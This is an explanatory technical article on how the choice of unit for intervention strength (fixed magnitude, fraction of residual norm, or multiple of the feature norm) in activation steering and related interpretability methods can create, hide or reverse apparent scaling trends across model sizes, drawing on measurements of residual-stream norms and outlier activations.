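# Intervention strength and model size: how the choice of unit creates or hides scaling trends in interpretability

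## Interventions on activations and claims about model size

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes some of a language model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and measures how the output changes. If adding a certain pattern of numbers to the activations makes the model write about Paris, the pattern probably plays some part in how the model represents Paris.

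Intervention strength is how much a researcher changes a model's activations. Within one model, choosing it is mostly a matter of tuning. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which too small a change has no visible effect and too large a change ruins the model's text. Comparing models of different sizes is harder, because the researcher has to decide what counts as the same change in a model with one billion parameters and in one with seventy billion. Depending on that decision, an effect can seem to grow, shrink or stay flat as model size increases.

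### The residual stream and normalisation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of d numbers) at each token position. The number d is the model's width. Larger models in a family are usually wider and have more layers.

The vector starts as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers for that token. In each layer, an attention module adds information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, adds the result of its own computation. After any layer, the vector equals the embedding plus everything the modules have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021),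 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, with the picture of a shared channel that every module reads from and writes to. The residual norm, written ‖h‖, is the length of the vector h at a given layer and position.

Modules in a standard transformer do not read h as it stands. They read a normalised copy. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the d entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which dates from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), skips the mean and only rescales:

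RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = ‖h‖ / √d

Here γ is a list of d learned scale factors and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Doubling every number in h also doubles RMS(h), so the result doesn't change. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on γ. A module therefore receives the direction of the residual stream but not its length.

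This matters for anyone who adds something to the stream. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to h. If the residual norm is 20, the direction of the stream turns by about 27 degrees. If the residual norm is 200, it turns by about 3 degrees. The addition is the same, but the next module reads a very different input in the first model and almost the old one in the second. (The angle does not settle how much the output will change, since later layers may be very sensitive to small turns in some directions and indifferent to large turns in others.)

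Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau prove that as the added vector grows without limit, the model's predictions stop depending on the prompt. This happens because every later module receives a normalised input, so what it adds stays bounded while the researcher's vector keeps growing. By the last layer, the vector is far larger than the rest of the activation. In their experiments, the model's prediction error rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off, as the proof implies.

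### Four kinds of intervention

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the raw coefficient. Researchers often compute v as a difference of means, which is the average activation over texts that show a concept or behaviour minus the average over texts that do not. Barez and colleagues report that such vectors reliably change how often a model refuses requests, among other behaviours, though a vector that works for one model or task may fail on another.

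To ablate a component, a researcher overwrites its output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks whether the behaviour of interest breaks. The component might be a whole MLP, a single neuron, or an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention module). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning as an activation.

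Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites, say, one MLP's output with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that MLP carries information about the landmark. Ablating the MLP would be a less specific test, since it would also remove whatever the MLP contributes to handling English sentences or statements about places. Patching leaves those contributions roughly unchanged because the two prompts share those features.

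In an adversarial attack on activations, an optimiser chooses the vector. The researcher specifies an output to cause or prevent and a limit ε on the length of the perturbation. The optimiser then searches, usually by following gradients, for the perturbation within that limit that is most effective at causing or preventing the output. This perturbation need not correspond to any concept. Optimised steering is similar. Barez and colleagues describe methods that search for a steering direction by maximising task performance or suppressing unwanted outputs, and that need much more computation than a difference of means.

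All four move an activation by some distance, but only in two of them does the researcher choose a number for it.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Length of the change | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds αv | α × ‖v‖ | The researcher's choice of α, and the length that v happens to have |
| Ablation | Replaces output a with zero or with its mean m | ‖a‖ or ‖a − m‖ | The model |
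| Activation patching | Replaces a with b from another run | ‖b − a‖ | The model and the pair of prompts |
| Adversarial attack | Adds the best perturbation found | At most ε | The researcher's choice of ε |

Ablation and patching vary in strength, even though they seem to be simply on or off. Zeroing a component that writes a long vector into the residual stream causes a larger change than zeroing one that writes a short vector. Steering has an explicit coefficient α, but the size of the change also depends on the length of the steering vector v. With α = 4, the change has length 20 if v has length 5, and length 60 if v has length 15. A difference-of-means vector can easily be longer in one model than in another, so readers cannot tell from α alone how far the activations moved.

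### What a scaling claim is

AI developers commonly release a model in several sizes, which together form a model series. To make a scaling claim, a researcher measures one effect in each model and judges whether it rises, falls or stays flat as size increases. The researcher often plots the effect against the logarithm of the parameter count and fits a line, whose slope gives the change in the effect for each doubling in size. Developers normally train each size separately, so even a line that fits well only describes how the effect varies across the series and does not isolate the influence of adding parameters.

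If steering becomes more effective as models grow, developers might hope to rely on it for future systems, and if it becomes less effective, they would look for other methods. A trend that came from the measurement would mislead them in either case.

The procedure can go wrong in both directions, as an example with sweetened tea shows. Suppose a taster notices sugar only above a concentration of 1%. She stirs 5 grams of sugar into each of a 200-millilitre cup, a one-litre jug and a five-litre pot of tea, giving concentrations of about 2.5%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Only the cup tastes sweet, so she concludes that large vessels of tea cannot be sweetened. This is a false null, meaning that an effect appears to be absent only because of the procedure.

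Now suppose she uses the scoop that comes with each vessel, which holds 1 gram for the cup, 20 for the jug and 250 for the pot. The concentrations become 0.5%, 2% and 5%. The cup tastes plain, the jug sweet and the pot very sweet, so sweetness seems to appear between the cup and the jug and grow from there, even though the tea is the same in all three. This is false emergence, an apparent growth with size caused by the procedure.

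Adding a vector of the same length at every model size can also hide a real trend. Suppose someone adds equal spoonfuls of sugar to three vessels of tea of different sizes, and the larger vessels hold a kind of tea in which sugar tastes stronger. The greater dilution in those vessels could cancel the stronger taste, so that all three taste alike. In a transformer, the amount of tea corresponds roughly to the residual norm and the amount of sugar to the length of the added vector. The comparison is loose, because equal concentrations are the right test for a taster but may not be for a language model.

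### The precedent: output metrics and emergent abilities

Researchers have already had a similar debate about how the choice of score affects scaling trends. In the early 2020s, several groups reported that large language models had emergent abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, at unpredictable sizes. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

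Their reasoning starts from a model's chance p of getting a single token right, which they assume improves smoothly with size. If a task needs L correct tokens in a row and the score is all or nothing, accuracy is roughly p multiplied by itself L times. For a five-digit answer, let p rise in even steps across four model sizes: 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%. Accuracy then goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%, which on a plot looks like nothing followed by a surge. The expected number of wrong digits falls from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, a straight line. (Treating the digits as independent is a simplification, as they acknowledge.)

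Schaeffer et al. (2023) tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on the metric, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size on the longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. Small test sets also accounted for part of the jump. With more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give full credit or none. The same study also made image models appear to have emergent abilities by using a harsh enough metric.

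Several replies have since narrowed the conclusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports performance on two multiple-choice exams at successive points in training. Performance began to improve only once the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level, and this held for two continuous scores as well as for accuracy. The choice of metric alone does not easily explain this, although a threshold in prediction error is not the same as a jump in parameter count. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed. Their results on an addition task fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. A series with one training run per size might therefore show a jump only because one run landed in the better cluster.

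Others have questioned the evidence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic that stay discontinuous when the metric changes, and criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed to detect emergence. The formula divides the range of scores by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85 divided by 10, or 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds cases where several continuous measures jump together.

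The practical advice from 2023 has nevertheless held up well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites the DataDecide testbed, in which continuous scores made results on five standard benchmarks more than 80% predictable from runs using 0.01% of the target computing power. Barez and colleagues (November 2026) seem justified in concluding that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, and that nobody yet knows in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

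Interpretability experiments have the same problem because they also need an output metric. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend using at least one metric that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

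But an intervention also has an input, and the size of that input needs a unit. This raises the parallel question of whether a trend across model sizes survives a change in that unit. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ask this about concept steering in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* The question takes more work to answer than the one about metrics, because a different unit means a different change to each model, and so different outputs, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore outputs they already had. New outputs aren't needed if an experiment covered a wide range of strengths in every model and recorded the length of each change. Anyone can then redraw its curves in another unit and see whether the trend is still there.

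## Measuring how large the activations are

To compare the size of a change across models, a researcher needs to know each model's residual norm. The researcher runs each model on ordinary text without intervening, saves the residual stream at every layer, and computes the length of each vector. This takes little compute. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), for example, takes its baseline from unsteered activations on a separate set of calibration texts. The norm depends on the layer, the model's width, the model family and the token, and any of these can change it several-fold.

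### Depth

In 2023, interpretability researchers measured the residual norm in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. Between layers 5 and 41 it grew exponentially, by about 4.5% per layer, and ended nearly five times as large. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth. But the norm grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models, and it shrank in places in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

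The researchers' explanation, which they called a guess, is that the growth helps the model override information it no longer needs. Suppose an early layer has written a vector v into the stream and v is no longer useful. A later layer could remove it by writing −v, but normalisation hides the length of v, so the right length for −v is hard to compute. It is easier to make v small relative to newer information, which happens steadily if every layer writes vectors 4.5% longer than the layer before. The growth seems to be built into the weights, which gives this explanation some support. The attention weights grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 produced outputs that also grew at that rate when fed random inputs of a fixed size.

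*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives a slower theoretical growth rate. If each layer adds about the same amount of variance, the total variance is proportional to the number of layers, so the norm grows with the square root of that number. Between layers 10 and 40 the norm would double, whereas growth of 4.5% per layer would multiply it by 3.7. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports faster average growth over the layers it analyses: about 8% per layer in Gemma-2-2B, 11% in GPT-2 small and 33% in Qwen3-8B-Base.

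This growth dilutes anything a researcher adds. Suppose someone adds a vector at layer 10 of GPT-2 XL whose length is 20% of the residual norm, and no later layer amplifies or removes it. Thirty layers on, the norm is 1.045³⁰ ≈ 3.7 times as long, so the vector is only about 5% of it, roughly a quarter of its original share. (The vector may still have a large effect, because the layers just after the injection read it at nearly full share and write their own outputs in response.)

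Larger models usually have more layers, so they may dilute an added vector more. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has 24 layers, and the 27-billion-parameter model has 64. A vector added halfway up passes through the remaining 12 layers in the small model and 32 in the large one. If the norm grew by 4.5% per layer in both, the vector would keep 59% of its initial share of the norm in the small model and 24% in the large one, so strengths matched at the layer of injection would no longer match in later layers.

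### Width

Call the width n (the d of the RMSNorm formula). If each of the n coordinates of a vector has a typical size s, the vector's length is

√(s² + s² + … + s²) = √(n s²) = s√n

With s = 1, the residual norm is 32 at a width of 1,024 and about 90.5 at a width of 8,192. The wider model's norm is 2.8 times as large even though its individual activations are no larger. A steering vector with a norm of 10 is therefore 31% of the residual norm in the narrow model and 11% in the wide one.

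In a model of width n, a random vector of length L has a typical component of L/√n along any one direction, such as the direction for Paris. If we rotate the axes so that the Paris direction is the first axis, the squares of the vector's n components still add up to L². Because the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, each square averages L²/n. For L = 10, the typical component is 0.31 at a width of 1,024 and 0.11 at a width of 8,192. A steering vector of length 10 that points exactly along the Paris direction has a component of 10 at both widths.

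Researchers often use a random vector of the same length as a control for a steering vector. In this example, the steering vector's component along the Paris direction is 32 times as large as the control's in the narrow model and 90 times as large in the wide one. The gap between steering vector and control could therefore widen with model size even if both models represent Paris in the same way. If the researcher instead sets the random vector's length to 10% of the residual norm, it is 3.2 in the narrow model and 9.05 in the wide one, and the vector's component along any one direction is about 0.1 in both. The same arithmetic applies to random noise added to a model's embeddings.

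All of this assumes that s stays the same as models get wider, which isn't true of real models. Wu and colleagues found that the residual norm in the Qwen3 series rises between some model sizes and falls between others, so multiplying by √n can't replace measuring the norm.

### Model family

Activation norms can differ between model families by more than width would predict. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models at five layers each. At every layer, the mean norm in GPT-J and Pythia was 4.8 to 20.1 times the norm in Llama. A vector that is 10% of the residual norm in GPT-J could therefore be about half to twice the length of the whole activation in Llama. Over the five layers, the norm grew by a factor of 8.8 in Llama and by less than 4 in the other two.

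Comparing models within one family helps, but their activations can still differ in size. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, measured the first-layer norm in 20 models from six families. The OLMo models had similar values across three generations, which the researchers attributed to an inherited training recipe. In the StarCoder family of code-writing models, the norm jumped at the 7-billion-parameter size. Someone who added the same vector to every StarCoder model at that layer might see its effect drop sharply between 3 and 7 billion parameters and mistake this for an effect of scale.

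### Outlier coordinates and outlier tokens

The formula s√n also assumes that the coordinates are of similar size. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, showed that in many models a few coordinates hold values up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B these are coordinates 1415 and 2533, and they are huge only at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts a common working definition, which requires a massive activation to be above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

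*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces these values to the MLPs of a few early layers, which greatly amplify any token that lines up with a certain direction. The residual stream is a running sum, so a huge value stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. In LLaMA-2-7B, the huge value appears after the second layer's MLP and remains until the final MLP, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026).

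One such coordinate can determine the norm almost by itself. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, of which 4,095 have size 1 and one has size 1,000. Its length is about 1,002, but without the outlier it would be about 64. A researcher who adds a vector with 10% of the full norm therefore adds a length of about 100, which is more than the length of the other 4,095 coordinates combined.

Unusually large activations occur most often at the first token of a text. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports the ratio of that token's norm to the usual norm in sixteen models, measured at the layer where the ratio is highest. The ratio was 310 in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 in Mistral-7B, but only 11 in Gemma-3-12B and between 1.5 and 2.7 in the OLMo-2 models. Within the Pythia series, it rose from 10 at 70 million parameters to 42 at 410 million, then fell to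 25 at 1.4 billion. Within the Qwen3.5 series, it fell from 5.7 in the smallest model to about 3.5 in the two largest.

These tokens can change a study's results. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein scored how similar a model's activations are from layer to layer, and Gemma-3-12B was the only one of sixteen models on the opposite side of their theoretical reference from the others. When they scaled every token's activation vector to the same length before averaging, Gemma-3-12B fell on the same side as the other models.

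### Mean, median or per-token norm

Researchers who scale their interventions to the residual norm differ in whether and how they reduce thousands of vector lengths to one number. *From Stories to Features* (2026) uses the mean of the token norms at each layer. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, uses the median. Chen, Han and Miyao use the root mean square (RMS) of every number in the layer's activations, pooled across all tokens. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the added vector to each token's own norm during steering.

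The choice would hardly matter without outliers. To show how much it can matter, this example uses a prompt of 100 tokens in which the first token has the peak ratio that Gahtan and colleagues measured and the other 99 have a norm of 1. The RMS column is the root mean square of the 100 norms, which differs from Chen, Han and Miyao's figure only by a factor of √n.

| Model | First token | Median norm | Mean norm | RMS norm |
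|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 1 | 4.1 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M | 42 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Pythia-70M | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a researcher adds a vector to every token and sets its length to 10% of the median activation norm, an ordinary token changes by 10% in all four models. If the length is 10% of the RMS norm instead, the change is 14% in Pythia-70M, 43% in Pythia-410M and 310% in Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of statistic alone makes the intervention three times as strong in Pythia-410M as in Pythia-70M, which could easily produce false emergence. The mean is less sensitive to tokens with very large norms, but it depends on the length of the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would be 4.1 times the median with 100 tokens and 1.3 times with 1,000.

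There is a good argument for scaling an added vector to each token's own norm. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out, a layer does not receive the norm directly, so training tunes the length of its output to the typical norm at that depth. At a token with an unusual norm, the same output turns the residual stream by a different angle. An added vector of fixed length has the same problem, and per-token scaling avoids it. But at the first token, per-token scaling would make the added vector up to 310 times as long as elsewhere, so anyone steering the whole prompt this way should probably skip that token.

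### Do activations lie near a sphere?

Even without the outliers, one number per layer is a fair summary only if the remaining tokens' activations have similar norms, which means they lie near the surface of a sphere. Some newer steering methods rely on this when they rotate an activation towards a concept without changing its length.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the assumption in seven models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, on ten collections of text. They computed the coefficient of variation of the norms (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which would be zero on a perfect sphere. At the last token of each prompt, it was typically about 10 to 15% in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, and it became small only at the final layer. Gemma's activations were far from spherical,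 with a coefficient three-quarters of the way through the layers that ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. They attribute this mostly to an extra normalisation step that Gemma applies to each module's output before adding it to the stream.

The spread depended even more on which tokens they counted. These are their averages at three-quarters depth:

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
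|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

The large values for whole prompts come mainly from the first few tokens. Most steering experiments modify generated tokens, whose activations were fairly uniform in size except in the base model (Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training).

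Other papers have read similar measurements as support for the sphere. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in eight models and found a coefficient of at most 15% in the later layers. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports tightly concentrated norms, using 40 prompts for each of seven models with widths from 2,304 to 8,192. The disagreement over Llama and Qwen is mostly about whether 10% counts as small, but the disagreement over Gemma is harder to explain. The first paper's 15% maximum covers Gemma-2-2B, while Aparin and Gaintseva found 51% for Gemma-2-9B on questions from the same benchmark. The gap could come from model size or from the choice of token, since the first paper read the end of the answer and Aparin and Gaintseva read the end of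 the prompt.

A spread of 15% is tolerable for most purposes. If a researcher adds a vector half as long as the mean norm, a token one standard deviation below the mean changes by 59% of its own norm, and one a standard deviation above changes by 43%. With Gemma's spread of 53%, these changes are 106% and 33%. Scaling by the median norm of the modified tokens therefore seems adequate for instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, while Gemma needs per-token scaling.

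### What to record

A reported norm is of little use to other researchers unless they can reproduce it, which requires four details.

A paper that reports a layer number should also state the total number of layers and whether counting starts at zero or one. An error of one layer is minor in the middle of GPT-2 XL, but not next to the early layer where massive activations appear.

The hook position is the exact point in the layer where the researcher's code reads the activation. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) specifies that it measures activations after the layer has added both its attention and its MLP output, so the measured activation is also the input to the next layer. This point exists in every standard transformer, whereas GPT-J and Pythia have no point between attention and MLP because they run the two in parallel.

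The record should specify which texts and token positions were averaged, and whether the average includes the first token and any padding (filler tokens that make the texts in a batch equal in length). The measured tokens should be the same kind that the experiment modifies. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) recomputes its scale for every task because activations at a questionnaire answer differ from those at a gambling decision.

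Finally, researchers should report the statistic with a measure of spread and state whether it is a length or an RMS per coordinate. The length is √n times the RMS, where n is the width. That factor is 32 at a width of 1,024 and 90.5 at 8,192, so the length can rise almost threefold between those widths while the RMS stays flat.

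## Choosing the unit of strength

Once researchers know each model's residual norm, they have to decide what to hold constant across models. The three common choices all add a vector in the same direction and differ only in how they set its length.

### Three units and their conversions

Let d be the vector for the feature a researcher wants to strengthen, such as a difference-of-means vector for Paris. Let u = d/‖d‖ be the unit vector in the same direction.

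- **Fixed magnitude:** h + a·u. The added vector has length a in every model.
- **Residual norm:** h + c‖h‖·u. The added vector is a fraction c of the residual norm, so c is the relative strength.
- **Feature norm:** h + k·d. The researcher adds k copies of the feature vector, at whatever length it has in that model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of directions and gives each one an activation level. For features that come from an SAE, the counterpart of ‖d‖ is the feature's typical maximum activation times the length of its direction, and k expresses strength as a multiple of that product.

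The conversion between units follows from writing the length of the added vector in three ways:

a = c‖h‖ = k‖d‖

If the residual norm is 100 and the feature norm is 18, then k = 1 is the same intervention as a = 18 or c = 0.18.

At one layer of one model, the three numbers are proportional to each other (apart from small differences if c scales to each token's own norm). Switching units therefore rescales the horizontal axis of the dose-response curve, which changes the slope but not the maximum effect. The effect per unit of k is the effect per unit of c multiplied by ‖d‖/‖h‖. This ratio differs between models, so switching units changes each model's slope by a different factor and can make a scaling trend appear or disappear.

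The raw coefficient α can stand for any of the three. It equals a if the researcher first scaled the steering vector to length 1, and k if they used the unscaled difference of means. Xenos and colleagues use α for c.

### Which studies use which unit

A fixed magnitude works well enough when researchers tune it for each model. In *Deep Noir*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) multiply a unit vector by 450 and then by a factor that an automatic search sets for each model and task. They picked 450 so that the added vector would fall within the range of residual norms they measured in their one-billion-parameter models, about 200 to 800.

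*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used steering vectors of length 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the autoencoders, because one stores its feature directions at length 1 and the other at varying lengths. But the steering formula divides each direction by its own length, so this difference should cancel out. A larger residual norm in Gemma is a more likely cause.

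Researchers who compare layers or models often prefer the residual norm as the unit. Xenos and colleagues explain that one fixed strength would be negligible at one injection site and overwhelming at another, so they test relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 in their three models. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) instead computes relative strength after the intervention, as ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖, where h is the original activation and h′ is the changed one. This version also works for methods that rotate or project the activation instead of adding to it. Many successful settings had modest values, while larger values more often came with unstable or degenerate text.

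*How Far Can You Steer?* steers four models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. At each layer, it rescales the seven steering vectors to their average length m, so that a coefficient α of 1 means the same strength for every behaviour. The coefficient is still not comparable between models, so the study also reports relative strength, |α|·m/r, where r is the average residual norm. Across 56 settings, prediction error on ordinary text rose with relative strength (a rank correlation of 0.82). This is good evidence that relative strength tracks the damage from steering, but only among models of similar size, since all four had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

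The case for the feature norm is that it keeps the change within the range the model normally produces. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a vision-language model with the difference between its average activations for threatening and neutral scenes, and k = 1 adds that difference once. In the layers used, this vector had a length of 33 to 59, while the residual norm was 244 to 391. The paper argues that residual-norm scaling would have made the intervention about seven times larger than any contrast in the data and ruined the output. That is a good reason not to use c = 1, but c = 0.15 would have given almost the same intervention as k = 1. The choice of unit only changes the intervention when the same setting is reused in another layer or model.

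In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) also express strength as a multiple of the difference of means, from −1.5 to 1.5. They fit a line to the model's preference for the target answer at seven strengths and call its slope "steerability". A behaviour with a longer difference vector can therefore score higher simply because each step moves the activations further.

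Wu and colleagues regard this same practice as a flaw. The procedure they call "naive" adds the unscaled difference of means with the same coefficient in every model, which is k·d. They object that the vector's length as a share of the residual norm varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across the Qwen3 series, so each model received a different intervention. Someone who measures strength in feature norms would reply that each model received the same intervention, one natural contrast. Looking at what a transformer does with an added vector helps settle this.

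### What normalisation passes on

If we ignore the learned scale factors, the next module receives RMSNorm(h) = √n · h/‖h‖, where n is the model's width. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to h.

First, split δ into two parts. One part is parallel to h and has signed length p. The other, δ⊥, is perpendicular to h. When δ is small, only the parallel part changes the length of h noticeably, so

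‖h + δ‖ ≈ ‖h‖ + p

Dividing by this new length is nearly the same as dividing by ‖h‖ and multiplying by (1 − p/‖h‖). Writing ĥ for h/‖h‖ and dropping products of small terms gives

(h + δ)/‖h + δ‖ ≈ ĥ + δ/‖h‖ − (p/‖h‖)·ĥ

The last term cancels the parallel part of δ. What remains is

change in RMSNorm(h) ≈ √n · δ⊥/‖h‖

Only the part of the added vector δ that is perpendicular to the residual h changes the module's input, and normalisation divides that part by the residual norm. The normalised activation has length √n, so the module's input changes by a fraction ‖δ⊥‖/‖h‖ of its length. If δ = c‖h‖·u, this fraction is c‖u⊥‖, which doesn't depend on the residual norm or the width.

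*A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (Lei, 2026) proves the same result and bounds the error. *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses the result to explain how normalisation limits growth inside a transformer. If an earlier operation has enlarged the activation, the next normalisation shrinks any perturbation by the same factor. LayerNorm also removes any part of δ that is equal in every coordinate, which follows from the comparison in *Transforming Rank* (2026).

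Part of this result holds for additions of any size. RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, so h + c‖h‖·u gives the same output as ĥ + c·u, where ĥ = h/‖h‖. The next module's input therefore depends on c and the angle between u and h, but not separately on the residual norm. This is a strong argument against using a fixed magnitude to compare models.

### Limits of the argument

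Under the first-order formula, doubling c doubles the change, but this fails for large additions. Lei's bound on the error is 0.8% of the output's length when the added vector is 5% as long as the activation, and 3.7% when it is 10% as long. With a perpendicular vector at c = 0.2, the normalised activation moves by 0.197 of its length, close to the predicted 0.2. At c = 1 it moves by 0.77 instead of 1, and doubling c to 2 increases the movement only to 1.05 instead of 2.

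The angle between u and h also matters. If it is 30 degrees, only half of the added vector is perpendicular to h, so c = 0.2 acts like 0.1 on the next module. A model whose feature vector points in nearly the same direction as its typical activation could seem hard to steer for this reason alone.

The parallel part still affects later layers, because it stays in the residual stream and makes it longer, so whatever those layers write forms a smaller share of the total. Lei also cites Vardhan and Teja (2026), who compared perturbations of equal length in Pythia models. Changes in direction damaged language modelling up to 42.9 times as much as changes in magnitude did, but changes in magnitude did more damage to the processing of syntax.

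The largest gap in the argument is that it doesn't account for models being more sensitive to some directions than to others. This comes partly from the learned scale factors in RMSNorm. The derivative in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) shows that RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate of the change by its own factor. The same change therefore comes out twenty times as large in a coordinate with a factor of 2 as in one with a factor of 0.1.

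The effect of an added vector also depends on the module's weights. For small additions, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) writes the change in an MLP's output as a product of the MLP's sensitivity, the derivative of the normalisation, and the added vector. Scaling by the residual norm corrects for the normalisation but not for the MLP's sensitivity, which can differ between directions and between models.

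In *How Far Can You Steer?*, random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors left the target behaviours almost unchanged, while the steering vectors shifted them by 12 percentage points on average. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, study the same inequality in side effects. They estimate the damage from changing h to h′ as

(h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

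where Σ is a matrix that records how large the model's activations usually are in each direction. If activations are typically ten times as large along one direction as along another, a change of the same length counts as a hundred times as damaging there. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this estimate had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. A plain norm would treat all of these changes as equal.

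The effect of a given coefficient can also depend on depth. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales its steering coefficients by the residual norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. At layer 24, the same coefficients made the text incoherent. The paper attributes this to the added vectors being 2.5 times as long as at layer 22. But the residual stream was also 2.5 times as long, so the relative change in the next module's input should have been about the same. Layer 24 is close to the output, and the layers there may respond differently. At a late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, the same scaling was too weak, and most features needed a larger coefficient than any tested.

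### One set of models, three trends

The following example shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Three models of increasing size have these norms:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual norm ‖h‖ | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Feature norm ‖d‖ | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Ratio ‖d‖/‖h‖ | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Three researchers each steer all three models. One adds a vector of length 10, one adds 20% of the residual norm, and one adds the feature vector once. The conversions give the size of each intervention in every unit, listed from the small model to the large one:

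| Setting | Length added | Relative strength | Multiple of feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.67, 0.56, 0.19 |
| c = 0.2 | 10, 20, 40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.67, 1.11, 0.74 |
| k = 1 | 6, 18, 54 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.27 | 1, 1, 1 |

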